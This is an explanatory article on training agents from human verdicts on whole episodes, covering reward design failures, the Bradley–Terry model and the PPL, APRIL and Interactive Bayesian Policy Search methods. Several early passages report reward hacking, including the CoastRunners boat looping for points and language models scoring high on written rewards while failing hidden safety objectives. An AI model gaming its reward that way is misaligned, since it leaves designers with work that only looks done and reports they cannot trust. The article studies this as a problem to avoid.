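# Training agents from human verdicts on whole episodes instead of a written reward function

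## A person's verdict on an episode in place of a reward function

Reinforcement learning trains a program or robot, called the agent, by trial and error. Usually a programmer writes a formula that scores everything the agent does, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour until the scores are high. For many tasks nobody can write a good formula, but most people can watch an attempt and tell whether it went well. One branch of the field replaces the formula with those judgements. Its older name is preference-based reinforcement learning, and its newer, broader name is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011.

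Take a walking robot that has to carry a full glass of water across a room. Perhaps fifty times a second it reads its sensors and sends commands to its joints. The situation at one such moment is a *state* and the command is an *action*. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, and training consists of changing that rule. One walk across the room, from start to finish, is an *episode*. Its record, the sequence of states and actions τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), is a *trajectory*. A *reward function* gives each step a number r, and the *return* is the sum over the episode:

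G(τ) = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Many algorithms shrink later rewards slightly before adding them up, which changes little here. No two walks are exactly alike, so the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest average return.

### What a written reward leaves out

Reward functions already exist for a task very close to this one. In *Hold My Beer*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid to walk with a nearly full cup, using thirteen weighted task terms and some further penalties. Six of the terms concern the legs and trunk, such as walking speed, body height and the timing of footsteps. The other seven mostly concern the hand's position, acceleration and tilt. None of the thirteen measures the liquid. They reward a steady, level hand instead, on the sensible guess that this keeps the liquid in the cup.

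Poorly balanced weights can also reward the wrong behaviour. The term for a steady hand has weight 10 and peaks when the hand does not accelerate, while the term for walking forward at the commanded speed has weight 1.5. Suppose a single learner received both, with a command to walk at 1 metre per second. A robot that walks at exactly that speed, with a hand acceleration of 2 m/s², scores 10 × e^(−0.25 × 2²) + 1.5 ≈ 5.2 per step from these two terms. A robot that stands rigid scores 10 + 1.5 × e^(−4) ≈ 10.0, almost twice as much, because it spills nothing, even though it ignores the command to walk. Li and colleagues avoided this conflict by training separate learners for the arms and legs, each with its own reward. When they trained one learner on the whole body instead, the real robot took sluggish, hesitant steps, probably because the upper-body terms had too much influence.

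In *SteadyTray* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid carried loose objects on a tray, including a water-filled wine glass. A policy rewarded for keeping the tray level, but not for anything about the object, kept the object upright and on the tray in 47.4% of simulated trials. Adding two reward terms for the object, and a new module that could sense it, raised success to about 96%. Some of that gain came from the sensing and the module, so the gap overstates the effect of the missing terms. The total reward can also mislead. A single policy trained from scratch on all the terms reached a similar total reward, but much of it came from walking. Under random pushes, this policy succeeded in 44% of trials, against 73% to 85% for the modular designs.

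The designer of a reward function can always leave out something that matters. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), a robot carries a cup over a laptop because its reward has no term for distance from the laptop, and a person has to step in.

An agent trained hard enough will find such gaps. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the best-known case, a boat-racing game called CoastRunners in which researchers used the game's own score as the reward. The boat found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. More capable agents still have this problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports that current language models earn high written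 rewards while doing badly on safety objectives hidden from them, and that reinforcement learning on the written reward widens the difference between the two.

Designers mostly adjust rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) collected accounts of how the reward formulas in eight self-driving publications were designed. In all eight cases, the researchers had adjusted terms or weights by hand until the behaviour looked right. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for a simulated lunar lander. All of them watched pairs of recorded landings, saw which landing in each pair an expert preferred, and could check whether their weights gave that one the higher return. The five who had only this information changed the weights about 50 times on average,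 and agents trained on the results landed on the pad in 20% of attempts. The other six also saw a score, updated after every change, for how well their formula agreed with the expert's choices overall. They averaged 44 changes, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts. With groups this small, both percentages are rough. Even with the score, it took dozens of changes to turn the expert's verdicts into a formula by hand. The alternative is to let an algorithm learn from the verdicts directly.

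### The forms a verdict can take

The *trainer* is the person who judges, and a *verdict* is one judgement of an episode or a pair of episodes. Verdicts commonly take five forms.

| Form | The question, for the glass | What the trainer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse than a reference | Was this walk better than the best one so far? | A recording or clear memory of the reference |
| Choice between two new episodes | Which of these two walks was better? | Time to watch both |
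| Success or failure | Did the glass arrive full? | A fixed standard |
| Score | How good was this walk, from 1 to 5? | A scale that keeps its meaning from walk to walk |
| Ranking | What is the order of these five walks, best to worst? | Attention to all five together |

A person can compare an episode with the agent's own best attempt, but *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also allows comparison with a benchmark or a human expert's performance. In Schoenauer, Akrour and colleagues' *Programming by Feedback* (2014), the user's only input to training is choosing between pairs of episodes.

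Success marks are the simplest verdicts to give, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes yes-or-no answers as easy to collect and interpret. But they don't record how well an attempt went, so two successful walks get the same mark even if one nearly ended in a fall. As long as every attempt fails, the marks also give the agent nothing to learn from, whereas a person comparing two failed attempts can still say which was worse.

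Scores seem more informative than comparisons, but trainers are often unsure how to put a number on an attempt, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes scoring as taking more mental effort than comparing. The numbers also mean different things to different people. In a study with eight participants, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found that individuals did not even use the same number of rating levels. Rankings don't need a scale, and ranking five walks gives ten pairwise comparisons at once. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, doubt whether trainers can supply that extra information reliably.

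Even choosing between two episodes takes effort. In *FARPLS* (2024), 42 people each compared 105 pairs of robot pick-and-place movements. Those who used an interface that helped them settle on criteria and notice details gave more consistent verdicts but took longer than those with an ordinary side-by-side display.

Trainers judge the whole episode, even though the agent needs to know what to do at each step, because comparing single actions requires them to predict the consequences. Whether the robot should shorten its stride two metres from the table depends on everything that happens afterwards, and *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such comparisons demanding for this reason. A trainer who judges the whole episode can look at the glass at the end of the walk.

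An alternative to both formulas and verdicts is to show the agent how to do the task. A demonstration contains far more information than a verdict because it includes a good action for every step, but someone has to be able to produce it. According to *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), guiding a robot arm by hand requires safe access to the robot, a control mode that lets the arm yield to the hand, and a user who can move it comfortably. It is hard to see how anyone could guide a walking humanoid this way. Kaufmann and colleagues add that agents trained on demonstrations struggle to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. A trainer who gives verdicts does not need to know how to perform the task or program it. However, the agent has to find good behaviour itself, and Kaufmann and colleagues also warn that it may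 find behaviour that only looks good.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A trainer who prefers walk A today might prefer walk B tomorrow, especially if the two are nearly alike. Most methods allow for this with a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each episode has a *utility* U, a number for how much the trainer values it, and that

P(A preferred to B) = e^U(A) / (e^U(A) + e^U(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B)))

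The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If walk A has utility 2 and walk B has utility 1, the difference is 1 and the trainer prefers A with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. Equal utilities give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

The probability that a person prefers one walk to another depends only on the difference between the two walks' utilities. Adding 100 to every utility doesn't change this probability, so comparisons can show that one walk is better than another, but not that either is good enough. Success marks do show whether a walk is good enough, which is one reason to use them.

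The formula is also a *noise model*, an assumption about how often the trainer errs and on which pairs. Under this formula, the trainer errs often when the difference is small and rarely when it is large. Some versions, such as the one in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), multiply the difference by a constant β that represents the trainer's reliability. With β = 3, the 0.73 above becomes 0.95. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) allows other curves, including one for a trainer who never errs.

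Nobody knows the utilities in advance, so the algorithm looks for values that make the recorded verdicts probable under the formula. Each verdict adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 for a verdict for A and 1.31 for a verdict for B, so the less expected verdict, B, moves the estimate more.

To score walks that no trainer has seen, the algorithm needs a general rule. A common rule measures a few features of each state, such as the tilt of the glass, and gives each feature a weight. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) scores a trajectory by summing these weighted features over its steps. A learned score for whole trajectories is called a *utility estimate*, while a *reward model* is a learned score for single steps whose sums reproduce the verdicts. Researchers often fit reward models to verdicts on short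 clips rather than whole episodes.

### Two difficulties

A verdict carries little information. For a twenty-second walk at fifty steps a second, a written reward would return a thousand numbers, one per step. A choice between two such walks gives what Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, call 1-bit feedback. Palan (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, calls learning from preferences alone very inefficient because the algorithm must recover a continuous function of many variables from yes-or-no answers. How much the algorithm can learn from a verdict depends heavily on which episodes the trainer sees.

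The verdict also does not show which steps led to it, and working that out is called *credit assignment*. Suppose the trainer prefers walk A to walk B, and the model needs a difference in utility of about 1 to account for it. The algorithm could assign the whole difference to one smooth turn near the door, or a thousandth to each of a thousand steps. Both divisions fit the verdict equally well, but they would train very different robots. Further verdicts help only if the episodes differ in useful ways. For example, if two walks differ only in the turn, a preference for one suggests that the turn mattered.

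Verdicts are even harder to interpret when episodes start differently. If one robot began with a fuller glass, a verdict against it may reflect how full the glass was rather than how well the robot walked. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle comparisons between episodes with different starting situations.

Judging shorter pieces of behaviour eases both difficulties, because the same walk yields several verdicts and each verdict covers fewer steps. But the trainer again has to guess how the walk will turn out.

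### The training loop

Nearly all the methods repeat the same cycle. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, divide it into demonstration, ranking and self-training, and Wirth and colleagues give a general version. In more detail it has six steps:

1. The agent acts, and the program records one or more episodes under the current policy.
2. The program shows the trainer an episode or a pair. One such request is a *query*.
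3. The trainer judges it.
4. The program stores the trajectories and the verdict in an *archive*, where each verdict becomes a constraint on later estimates.
5. The algorithm refits the utility estimate or reward model to the archive.
6. The algorithm improves the policy against the new estimate, and the cycle starts again.

The fifth step makes the method practical. Once an estimate exists, the algorithm can use it to score new episodes without asking anyone, so a few verdicts can guide a long stretch of practice. (Some methods skip the estimate and adjust the policy directly from the verdicts.) But the estimate is a guess from limited evidence, and a policy trained against it will drift towards behaviour it scores too highly, much as the boat drifted into the lagoon. The trainer can see that behaviour in a fresh round of episodes and mark it down.

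## Swarm robots: each attempt judged against the best so far

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) presented one of the first methods to run this whole loop. The method, PPL, shows a trainer one robot episode at a time, and the trainer ranks it against earlier ones. A year later, the same three researchers changed how the program chooses the next episode to show and named the new version APRIL. They intended the work for swarm robots, which are simple machines that work together without a central controller, each acting only on what it senses nearby.

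### Why swarm robots needed verdicts

A swarm's task is set for the group as a whole, such as having twenty robots gather in one spot or spread out over a floor. But a programmer can only program the individual robots, and the group's behaviour depends on many interactions that are hard to predict. Akrour and colleagues compare the problem to designing an ant so that its colony carries out a given task. Someone who knows exactly what the colony should achieve may not know what a single ant should do at a given moment, and so cannot write a reward function for the ant.

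Kraus and Kuckling (2026) explain in *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* why scoring the group as a whole is also hard. A score that counts only the final result gives the learning algorithm little information early in training. If the designer adds terms for how the robots should reach that result, the robots may score well on those terms without doing the task, which is the same problem as in the boat race.

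Demonstrations were no easier to obtain in 2011. The robots in the PPL experiments had two motors and eight infrared sensors with a range of 6 cm, and a person can hardly act out what one such robot should do, let alone all of them at once. Most swarm researchers who used demonstrations took them from a policy that already worked. Kraus and Kuckling call this a bootstrapping paradox, because anyone who has such a policy does not need to learn it.

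Researchers have since found ways round this. In *Show me what you want*, Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues (2023) asked only for the robots' final positions and used an algorithm to work out how 20 robots could reach them. In simulation, the algorithm did about as well on four tasks as two methods that had the task's scoring formula, but it used fifty times as many simulation runs. Kraus and Kuckling built a tool for directing simulated robots with commands such as "come" and "leave". For *EgoSwarm*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 50 hours of people handling objects together while wearing cameras and other sensors. They combined these recordings with data from robots to train small robot teams, which succeeded in 72.2% of trials on average. These methods all work best when somebody can already picture the result or when a group of people could do the task by hand.

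There was also no good simulator. The computation needed to simulate a swarm grows faster than the number of robots, and manufacturing tolerances make cheap robots differ from one another, so a simulation of the standard model may not describe any of them well. Akrour and colleagues therefore wanted a method that could run on the robots themselves. It could not use information the robots lacked, such as their distance from the goal, and it had to work with only a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings from the trainer.

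### Describing an episode by shares of time

The algorithm needs a description of each episode before it can learn from a verdict. The robot has only its own log, which lists what the sensors measured and what the motors did at every time step. In the PPL experiments, the log contains ten numbers per step.

The program sorts these readings into groups as they arrive. It stores a reading as a new example if the reading differs from every stored example by more than a threshold ε in at least one of the ten numbers. Each stored example stands for a *sensori-motor state*. One state might correspond to "something close on the left, wheels turning right", but nobody has to name or interpret it. In the experiments, ε was 0.45 and the number of states stayed below 1,000. A smaller ε gives a finer description, but the number of states grows exponentially as ε shrinks.

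An episode then becomes a list of the fractions of time the robot spent in each state. For example, if the robot has found three states and spends 60% of an episode in the first, 40% in the second and none in the third, the list is (0.6, 0.4, 0).

The list does not record the order of events, so a robot that hits a wall and then finds the goal can get the same list as one that does both in the opposite order. The surroundings also need some variety, because in an empty arena every reading is alike and the robot finds only one state.

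Old verdicts stay usable as the robot discovers more of its surroundings. If the robot first encounters a fourth state in the twentieth episode, the program adds a zero to each of the nineteen earlier lists. A verdict that ranked (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) above (0.6, 0.4, 0) now ranks (0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0) above (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0), and the trainer does not have to rewatch any episodes. The verdicts would still apply if the controller changed, because the lists describe what the robot did, not the program that controlled it.

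In a maze, Akrour and colleagues tried describing each episode by the weights of the policy that produced it, a small neural network. This was a simpler description, with 121 weights instead of several hundred shares. But they found almost no learning, and the method needed as many episodes as a search with no utility estimate.

The trouble was how the weights affect behaviour, not how many there were. A tiny change to one weight can make the robot turn left instead of right at the first obstacle, and everything after that is different. Two almost identical networks can therefore deserve opposite verdicts, and two quite different networks may behave alike. The trainer reacts to the behaviour, so a score fitted to behaviour is much more likely to agree with the trainer than one fitted to weights.

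Behaviour can be described by time shares, but people can also help choose the description. *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors* (2023) trained a neural network on people's judgements of which swarm behaviours looked alike. A search using this network found all the known behaviours of a very simple one-sensor swarm, and two new ones for robots with two sensors.

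### From the archive to a utility estimate

The archive holds the list of shares for every episode the trainer has seen, together with *ranking constraints* such as "u₂ above u₁". In PPL the trainer places each new episode in a ranking of all the earlier ones, so t episodes give t(t − 1)/2 constraints, or 741 for 39 episodes. The trainer makes fewer than 741 comparisons because most of the constraints follow from others, but placing the thirty-ninth episode can still take six, even with binary search. In APRIL the trainer makes one comparison, between the new episode and the best so far, which adds one constraint.

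The utility estimate is a weighted sum of the shares:

J(u) = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

(Here the subscripts number the states. Elsewhere u₁, u₂ and so on are whole episodes.) A *ranking support vector machine*, a standard tool for learning from ordered pairs, finds the weights. It solves this problem:

minimise F = ½(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²) + C × (sum of all shortfalls ξ)

such that, for every verdict, J(better episode) − J(worse episode) ≥ 1 − ξ, with ξ ≥ 0

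Each verdict adds a constraint that the better episode should score at least 1 more than the worse one, a gap called the *margin*. Where verdicts contradict one another, some pairs can fall short of the margin, and each shortfall ξ adds Cξ to F. The first part of F keeps the weights small, so that the method does not fit a few verdicts by using extreme values. Like the Bradley–Terry model, the method uses only differences in utility, but unlike that model, it gives no probabilities, and a pair that exceeds the margin has no further effect on the weights.

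Take two episodes, u₁ = (0.6, 0.4, 0) and u₂ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), and suppose the trainer judged u₂ better. The difference u₂ − u₁ is (−0.4, 0.1, 0.3). The smallest weights that give a margin of 1 are proportional to this difference, divided by its squared length:

w = (−0.4, 0.1, 0.3) / 0.26 ≈ (−1.54, 0.38, 1.15)

With these weights J(u₁) ≈ −0.77 and J(u₂) ≈ 0.23, a difference of 1. (The example uses C = 100, APRIL's setting, at which a shortfall is never worth its cost here. At PPL's setting of C = 1, the cheapest solution would have smaller weights and would leave most of the margin unmet.)

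One verdict has now given all three states a value. The method handles credit assignment by dividing the credit according to how much more or less time the better episode spent in each state. The third state gets a high weight because only the better episode visited it, though it might have had nothing to do with the verdict. Later verdicts can correct this. Akrour and colleagues point out that a state's weight can rise and then fall during training, because reaching a state that is progress early on may be a waste of time once the robot has found something better.

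### PPL's diversity bonus

Once the program has an estimate, the robot practises without the trainer. The program makes seven random variations of the current policy's network weights, the robot runs each one, and the program keeps the policy with the best score. After several rounds, the program shows the trainer the best policy.

If the score were only J, the robot would have little reason to go anywhere new. A state that appears in no judged episode has weight 0, because nothing in the archive says whether it is good or bad. PPL therefore adds a bonus for being different from the episodes already in the archive:

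score = J(u) + α × (smallest difference between u and any archived episode)

To measure the difference between two episodes, the program counts the states that only one or only the other visited, a and b, and those that both visited, c:

difference = (a + b − c) / (√(a + c) × √(b + c))

Two episodes that visited exactly the same states get −1, the lowest possible value, regardless of how long the robot stayed in each. For example, (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) gets −1 when compared with u₂ because it visits the same three states, although it spends more than twice as much of its time in the third. An episode that visits those three states and one more gets about −0.58.

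During training, the factor α grows after each episode that is an improvement and shrinks by a smaller amount after each one that is not, so a fixed number of failures cancels one success.

The program also needs two episodes to start from, and most random policies do nothing worth ranking. So PPL takes a batch of random policies and picks the one that spreads its time most evenly over many states, then the one that differs most from it. This precaution made hardly any difference after the first few steps of the experiments.

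A toy problem called RiverSwim shows what the bonus is for. The agent starts at the left end of a row of N positions and has to reach the right end, and the trainer prefers whichever episode gets further. If the best episode so far reached position 5, position 6 has weight 0, so J gives an episode that reaches it the same score as one that stops at 5. The bonus breaks the tie in favour of position 6. Akrour and colleagues prove that each random variation of the best policy has at least a 1 in eN chance of going exactly one position further, where e ≈ 2.72 (about 1 in 27 for ten positions). They also prove that the program will choose such a policy over those already in the archive, and over worse ones if α is small enough. The proof covers only this problem, with a trainer who never makes a mistake.

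### APRIL's expected utility of selection

The diversity bonus rewards every new state equally, including useless ones. In APRIL, Akrour and colleagues replaced it with a score that estimates the quality of whichever episode is better, the candidate or the best so far.

Many sets of weights agree with the verdicts in the archive, and together they form the *version space*. After the single verdict in the example, it contains all the weights that score u₂ above u₁. Some of these would also score a new candidate above u₂, and others would not. For each set of weights, take the utility of whichever episode wins, and then average over the version space:

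EUS(u) = average over w of max(J(u), J(u_best))

This is the *expected utility of selection*. A candidate scores well if there is a fair chance the trainer will like it a great deal. The risk that the trainer will dislike it lowers the score only a little, because the robot still has its best episode so far.

The idea comes from recommendation systems. A website that shows a customer several products wants to include something the customer will like and also to learn from the choice. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, proved that the same set of products can serve both aims if customers always pick what they like best. The set with the highest expected utility of selection is then also the best question to ask before the next recommendation. Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, showed that the loss from asking such a question stays within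 a fixed bound when people make errors of the Bradley–Terry kind, and that under certain conditions the search gets as close as one likes to the best option if the questions continue long enough. These guarantees apply when the program is free to choose every option it shows, whereas APRIL always keeps the best episode so far as one of the two, which makes the comparison easier for a trainer who has already seen it.

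APRIL also cannot compute the average exactly. The version space has as many dimensions as there are states, so the program takes two shortcuts. It runs the support vector machine once as if the trainer had preferred the candidate, and once as if the trainer had preferred the old best. The two sets of weights that come out, w⁺ and w⁻, stand in for the averages over the two parts of the version space. To estimate how likely each outcome is, the program uses 1/F, the inverse of the quantity that the machine minimised. If the imagined verdict fits well with the earlier ones, small weights can satisfy them all and F is low. If it fits badly, the weights have to be large and F is high. The selection score is then

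J⁺(candidate) / F⁺ + J⁻(best so far) / F⁻

where J⁺ and J⁻ are the utility estimates with weights w⁺ and w⁻.

Now let the candidate in the example be u₃ = (0.1, 0.2, 0.7).

| | If u₃ wins | If u₃ loses |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (−1.28, −0.51, 1.79) | (−2.31, 3.08, −0.77) |
| Objective F | 2.56 | 7.69 |
| Best episode afterwards | u₃ | u₂ |
| Its utility | 1.03 | 0.85 |
| Utility divided by F | 0.40 | 0.11 |

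The two objectives differ by a factor of three, which the method treats as odds of 3 to 1 that u₃ will win. These odds are reasonable because u₃ spends even more time in the third state and even less in the first, and the earlier verdict favoured both changes. Adding the bottom row gives a selection score of about 0.51.

A near copy of the best episode scores much lower. For example, (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) differs from u₂ by only a tenth of the time in each of two states. The odds are close to even, at 4 to 3, but its score is only 0.05. The machine needs very large weights to separate two such similar episodes by a full margin, whichever one wins, so F is 25 in one case and 33 in the other. The inverses 1/F are not probabilities, because they need not add up to 1. Here that helps the trainer, who is not shown almost identical pairs.

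New states no longer need a bonus either. Suppose the robot discovers a fourth state and spends half an episode there, so that its shares of time in the four states are (0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5). The estimate from the first verdict gives this episode 0.15, less than the 0.23 of u₂, because the new state has zero weight. APRIL also calculates how the weights would change if the trainer liked the episode. The fourth state would then get a weight of about 1.5, and the episode's selection score is 0.42, slightly below that of u₃.

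Akrour and colleagues tested the shortcuts on an artificial problem with a hidden set of weights and 1,000 random candidates. The results were close to those of a much slower method that averaged over 10,000 sampled sets of weights. They acknowledge, however, that the guarantees for the exact score do not apply to the approximate one. The approximation also worsened somewhat as the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100, and the advantage over choosing candidates at random narrowed. This matters because real logs can produce far more dimensions, with Sebag (2013), in *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*, putting the number in practice above 1,000.

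### Four tasks with a simulated trainer

In the PPL and APRIL experiments, every verdict came from a formula rather than a person, and all the robots, cars and patients were simulated.

| Task | Which episode the formula preferred | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maze (PPL) | The one that came closer to the goal or reached it sooner | 39 episodes shown, against 140 when the search used the verdicts directly |
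| Two robots (PPL) | The one in which they explored more of the floor while close together | About a tenth as many episodes as with direct use |
| Mountain car (APRIL) | The one that came closer to the top or reached it sooner | Level with inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 verdicts |
| Cancer dosing (APRIL) | The one that ended with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity | Level with inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 verdicts |

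In the maze, a robot had up to 2,000 time steps to reach a green zone on the far side. A perfect run takes about 1,000. With such short-range sensors, the robot couldn't tell one place away from the walls from another. The comparison method used the same kind of random search but had no utility estimate, so the trainer had to judge every variation. PPL first reached the green zone after 39 episodes on average, and the comparison method after 140. PPL needed fewer episodes because the robot practiced between verdicts, using the estimate to discard poor policies before the trainer saw them.

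This saving required more robot time. In the maze, PPL ran ten rounds of seven variations for each episode it showed, or roughly 2,600 unwatched episodes by the time it reached the goal. At ten steps a second, a real robot would have to drive continuously for about six days to complete them. That is a serious drawback for a method meant to do without a simulator, even though it adds no work for the trainer.

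A third method, novelty search, did not use the verdicts and instead looked for behaviour it had not yet produced. In a four-by-four grid version of RiverSwim, it found the best route by about the twentieth episode, while PPL took until about the thirtieth. In the maze, it did worse than both of the other methods. The trainer's preferences are useful in a larger space, though a small one can be searched without them.

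The two-robot task is the only one of the four that resembles a swarm. Both robots ran the same policy, and the trainer's formula counted the floor tiles either one explored while the other was nearby. Most policies let the robots wander apart, and their sensors could barely tell another robot from a wall. On this task, PPL needed about a tenth as many episodes as using the verdicts directly.

Using one policy for both robots also avoids the need to work out which robot earned the verdict, a problem that matters for mixed teams. In Kim, Lee and colleagues' *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning* (2025), five simulated boats defended an area against five others, and a computer script labelled their behaviour. A reward model predicted 80.6% of the script's preferences about avoiding dangerous crossings when the script judged the team as a whole, and 99.3% when it marked each boat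 as good or poor. For a simple rule about staying inside a circle, both kinds of label gave 99.9%. A verdict on the whole group seems to be enough when each member's part is easy to identify, but it seems to lose information when the members' actions depend on one another.

Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on two standard problems instead of robots. In mountain car, a car has to reach the top of a hill, and the policy sets its acceleration from its position and speed. In the cancer problem, the policy chooses a drug dose each month for a year, and higher doses shrink the tumour but make the treatment more toxic. They compared APRIL with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works out a reward function from a demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy after about seven rounds on the car and two on the cancer problem. APRIL needed about 15 rounds to catch up on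 each, with one yes-or-no verdict per round. CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser, did not catch up on either within the same period.

According to Sebag, the demonstration was the best of 1,000 trajectories, and she concludes that demonstrating the target behaviour is worth about 15 bits of feedback. This is less surprising than it sounds, because picking one trajectory out of 1,000 already takes about 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Sebag also reports that APRIL did significantly better than PPL on the cancer problem, which is the most direct evidence that the new selection score was an improvement.

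Fifteen verdicts is very few by later standards. Akrour (2024), in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, estimates that preference-based methods using deep neural networks need more than 500, and attributes part of the difference to their simpler ways of choosing what to show people. Those methods also handle much bigger tasks. APRIL's policies had only two inputs and one output, and nobody has shown that 15 verdicts would be enough for a swarm.

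### What the formulas left out

Akrour and colleagues used formulas so that others could repeat their experiments, which is a good reason when comparing algorithms. But the formulas gave every task a scoring rule, which the method was meant to do without. The experiments show that the program can recover a hidden preference from a small number of correct comparisons, but they did not test whether a person watching a swarm could supply those comparisons.

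Unlike a person, a formula can measure distances exactly and use a perfect record of the best episode. The only allowance for human limits was in the maze, where two episodes counted as a tie if they were within 50 distance units or 50 time steps of each other. A person can also get bored. Sebag lists having to watch the robot's demonstrations as a drawback of the approach, especially when they are long.

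Akrour and colleagues also suggest in both papers that a trainer may like or dislike an episode because of only part of it. A robot might wander about for 1,900 steps and then line up neatly with its neighbour in the last 100. The trainer approves because of the ending, but the utility estimate gives most of the credit to the states in which the robot wandered, because it spent most of its time there. The researchers proposed learning from verdicts by assuming that only part of the episode earned them, but did not try this in either paper.

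In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag later had a person train a physical robot. They report that APRIL's assumption of error-free verdicts did not hold in that setting, and that they had to change the method to allow for the trainer's mistakes.

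## Small robots trained by people who make mistakes

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's *Interactive Robot Education* (2013) presents Interactive Bayesian Policy Search, a successor to APRIL that treats every verdict as possibly wrong. The next year, Schoenauer and colleagues extended the method to more tasks under the name Programming by Feedback. In the two papers, the researchers tried the method on two small physical robots and three simulated tasks.

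They expected trouble both early and late in training. Early on, every attempt is very poor, so the trainer has little reason to prefer one to another. Near the end, the attempts are all good and differ only slightly. In either case, a discouraged trainer may start to answer carelessly, which makes the next attempts worse.

### One new episode or two

Schoenauer and colleagues considered showing two new episodes per query. They kept APRIL's method, in which the trainer compares each new episode with their memory of the best one so far, because it tires the trainer less. For ten verdicts, the trainer watches eleven episodes instead of twenty. The program's search is also easier because it needs one new policy per query rather than two.

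The drawback is that the most informative pair may not include the best episode so far. Akrour and colleagues prove that if the program can choose both episodes freely, the pair picked by APRIL's selection score is worth at most about M/20 less than the best possible pair, even with a fallible trainer. Here M is the largest difference in utility at which the trainer can still err. They have no such proof for pairs that must include the best episode so far, only an argument that these should do reasonably well. If the trainer never errs, pairing the episode that has the highest expected utility with its best partner gives at least 75% of the best possible value. The best episode so far usually has a high expected utility, though not always the highest.

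The other weakness is that the trainer has to remember the best episode. If nine attempts in a row fail to beat it, the trainer has to compare the next attempt with something from ten episodes ago. A wrong answer can also make a worse episode the new reference. The archive limits the damage because it keeps the earlier verdicts, and the program bases its final policy on all of them. Neither paper compared the two ways of asking, and the simulated trainers always had a perfect record of the reference.

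Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had already tried new pairs in 2012, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, but they used clips instead of whole episodes. Most of their clips are 10 or 20 time steps long, and both clips in a pair begin from the same situation, so neither starts with an advantage. The designer chooses the range of starting situations. In a bicycle-balancing task, most starting positions lead to a fall whatever the rider does, so clips from them look much alike. Wilson and colleagues therefore started the bicycle close to upright.

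The program takes two policies that both fit the verdicts so far and looks for a starting situation in which they behave very differently. The large difference also makes the clips easier to tell apart. A slower variant predicts how much each possible query would change the program's estimate of the right policy. On the mountain car task, it took more than 500 random queries to match 50 queries chosen by the slower variant. On the bicycle, and on a simulated gymnast that had to swing up into a handstand, choosing queries carefully made little difference.

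The method needs a simulator that can start from any state. A person training a physical robot would have to set up each starting situation by hand. The trainer also has to judge each clip out of context. In the mountain car task, the car has to back up the opposite slope to gather speed, so ten good steps can look like movement away from the goal. This difficulty did not arise for Wilson and colleagues because their trainer was a program that compared each clip with the behaviour of a nearly optimal policy.

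### A threshold for mistakes

Interactive Bayesian Policy Search keeps APRIL's weighted sum of time spent in each state, except that later steps count for less. The squares of the weights always add up to 1, which fixes the scale of the utilities. Let z be the utility of episode A minus that of episode B. The noise model gives the trainer a threshold δ:

- If z is δ or more, the trainer always prefers A.
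- If z is −δ or less, the trainer always prefers B.
- In between, the trainer prefers A with probability 1/2 + z/(2δ).

With δ = 0.4 and z = 0.1, for example, the trainer picks the better episode 62.5% of the time. In this model the trainer makes no mistakes on episodes that differ by more than the threshold, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model a trainer can get any pair wrong.

Nobody knows the threshold in advance, so Akrour and colleagues treat it as equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and M, with a separate threshold for each verdict. If the program assumed one fixed threshold for the trainer, a single bad mistake would force it up for every verdict, and the reliable verdicts would count for much less. Separate thresholds can slow down learning from a consistent trainer, but they allow for a trainer who changes their mind, or for several people taking turns.

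The program then averages over the possible thresholds. Suppose z lies between 0 and M. For thresholds below z, the trainer is certain to prefer A, and for thresholds above z, the probability is 1/2 + z/(2δ). The average is

P(A preferred) = (1/M) × [ ∫₀ᶻ 1 dδ + ∫_z^M (1/2 + z/(2δ)) dδ ]

= (1/M) × [ z + (M − z)/2 + (z/2) × ln(M/z) ]

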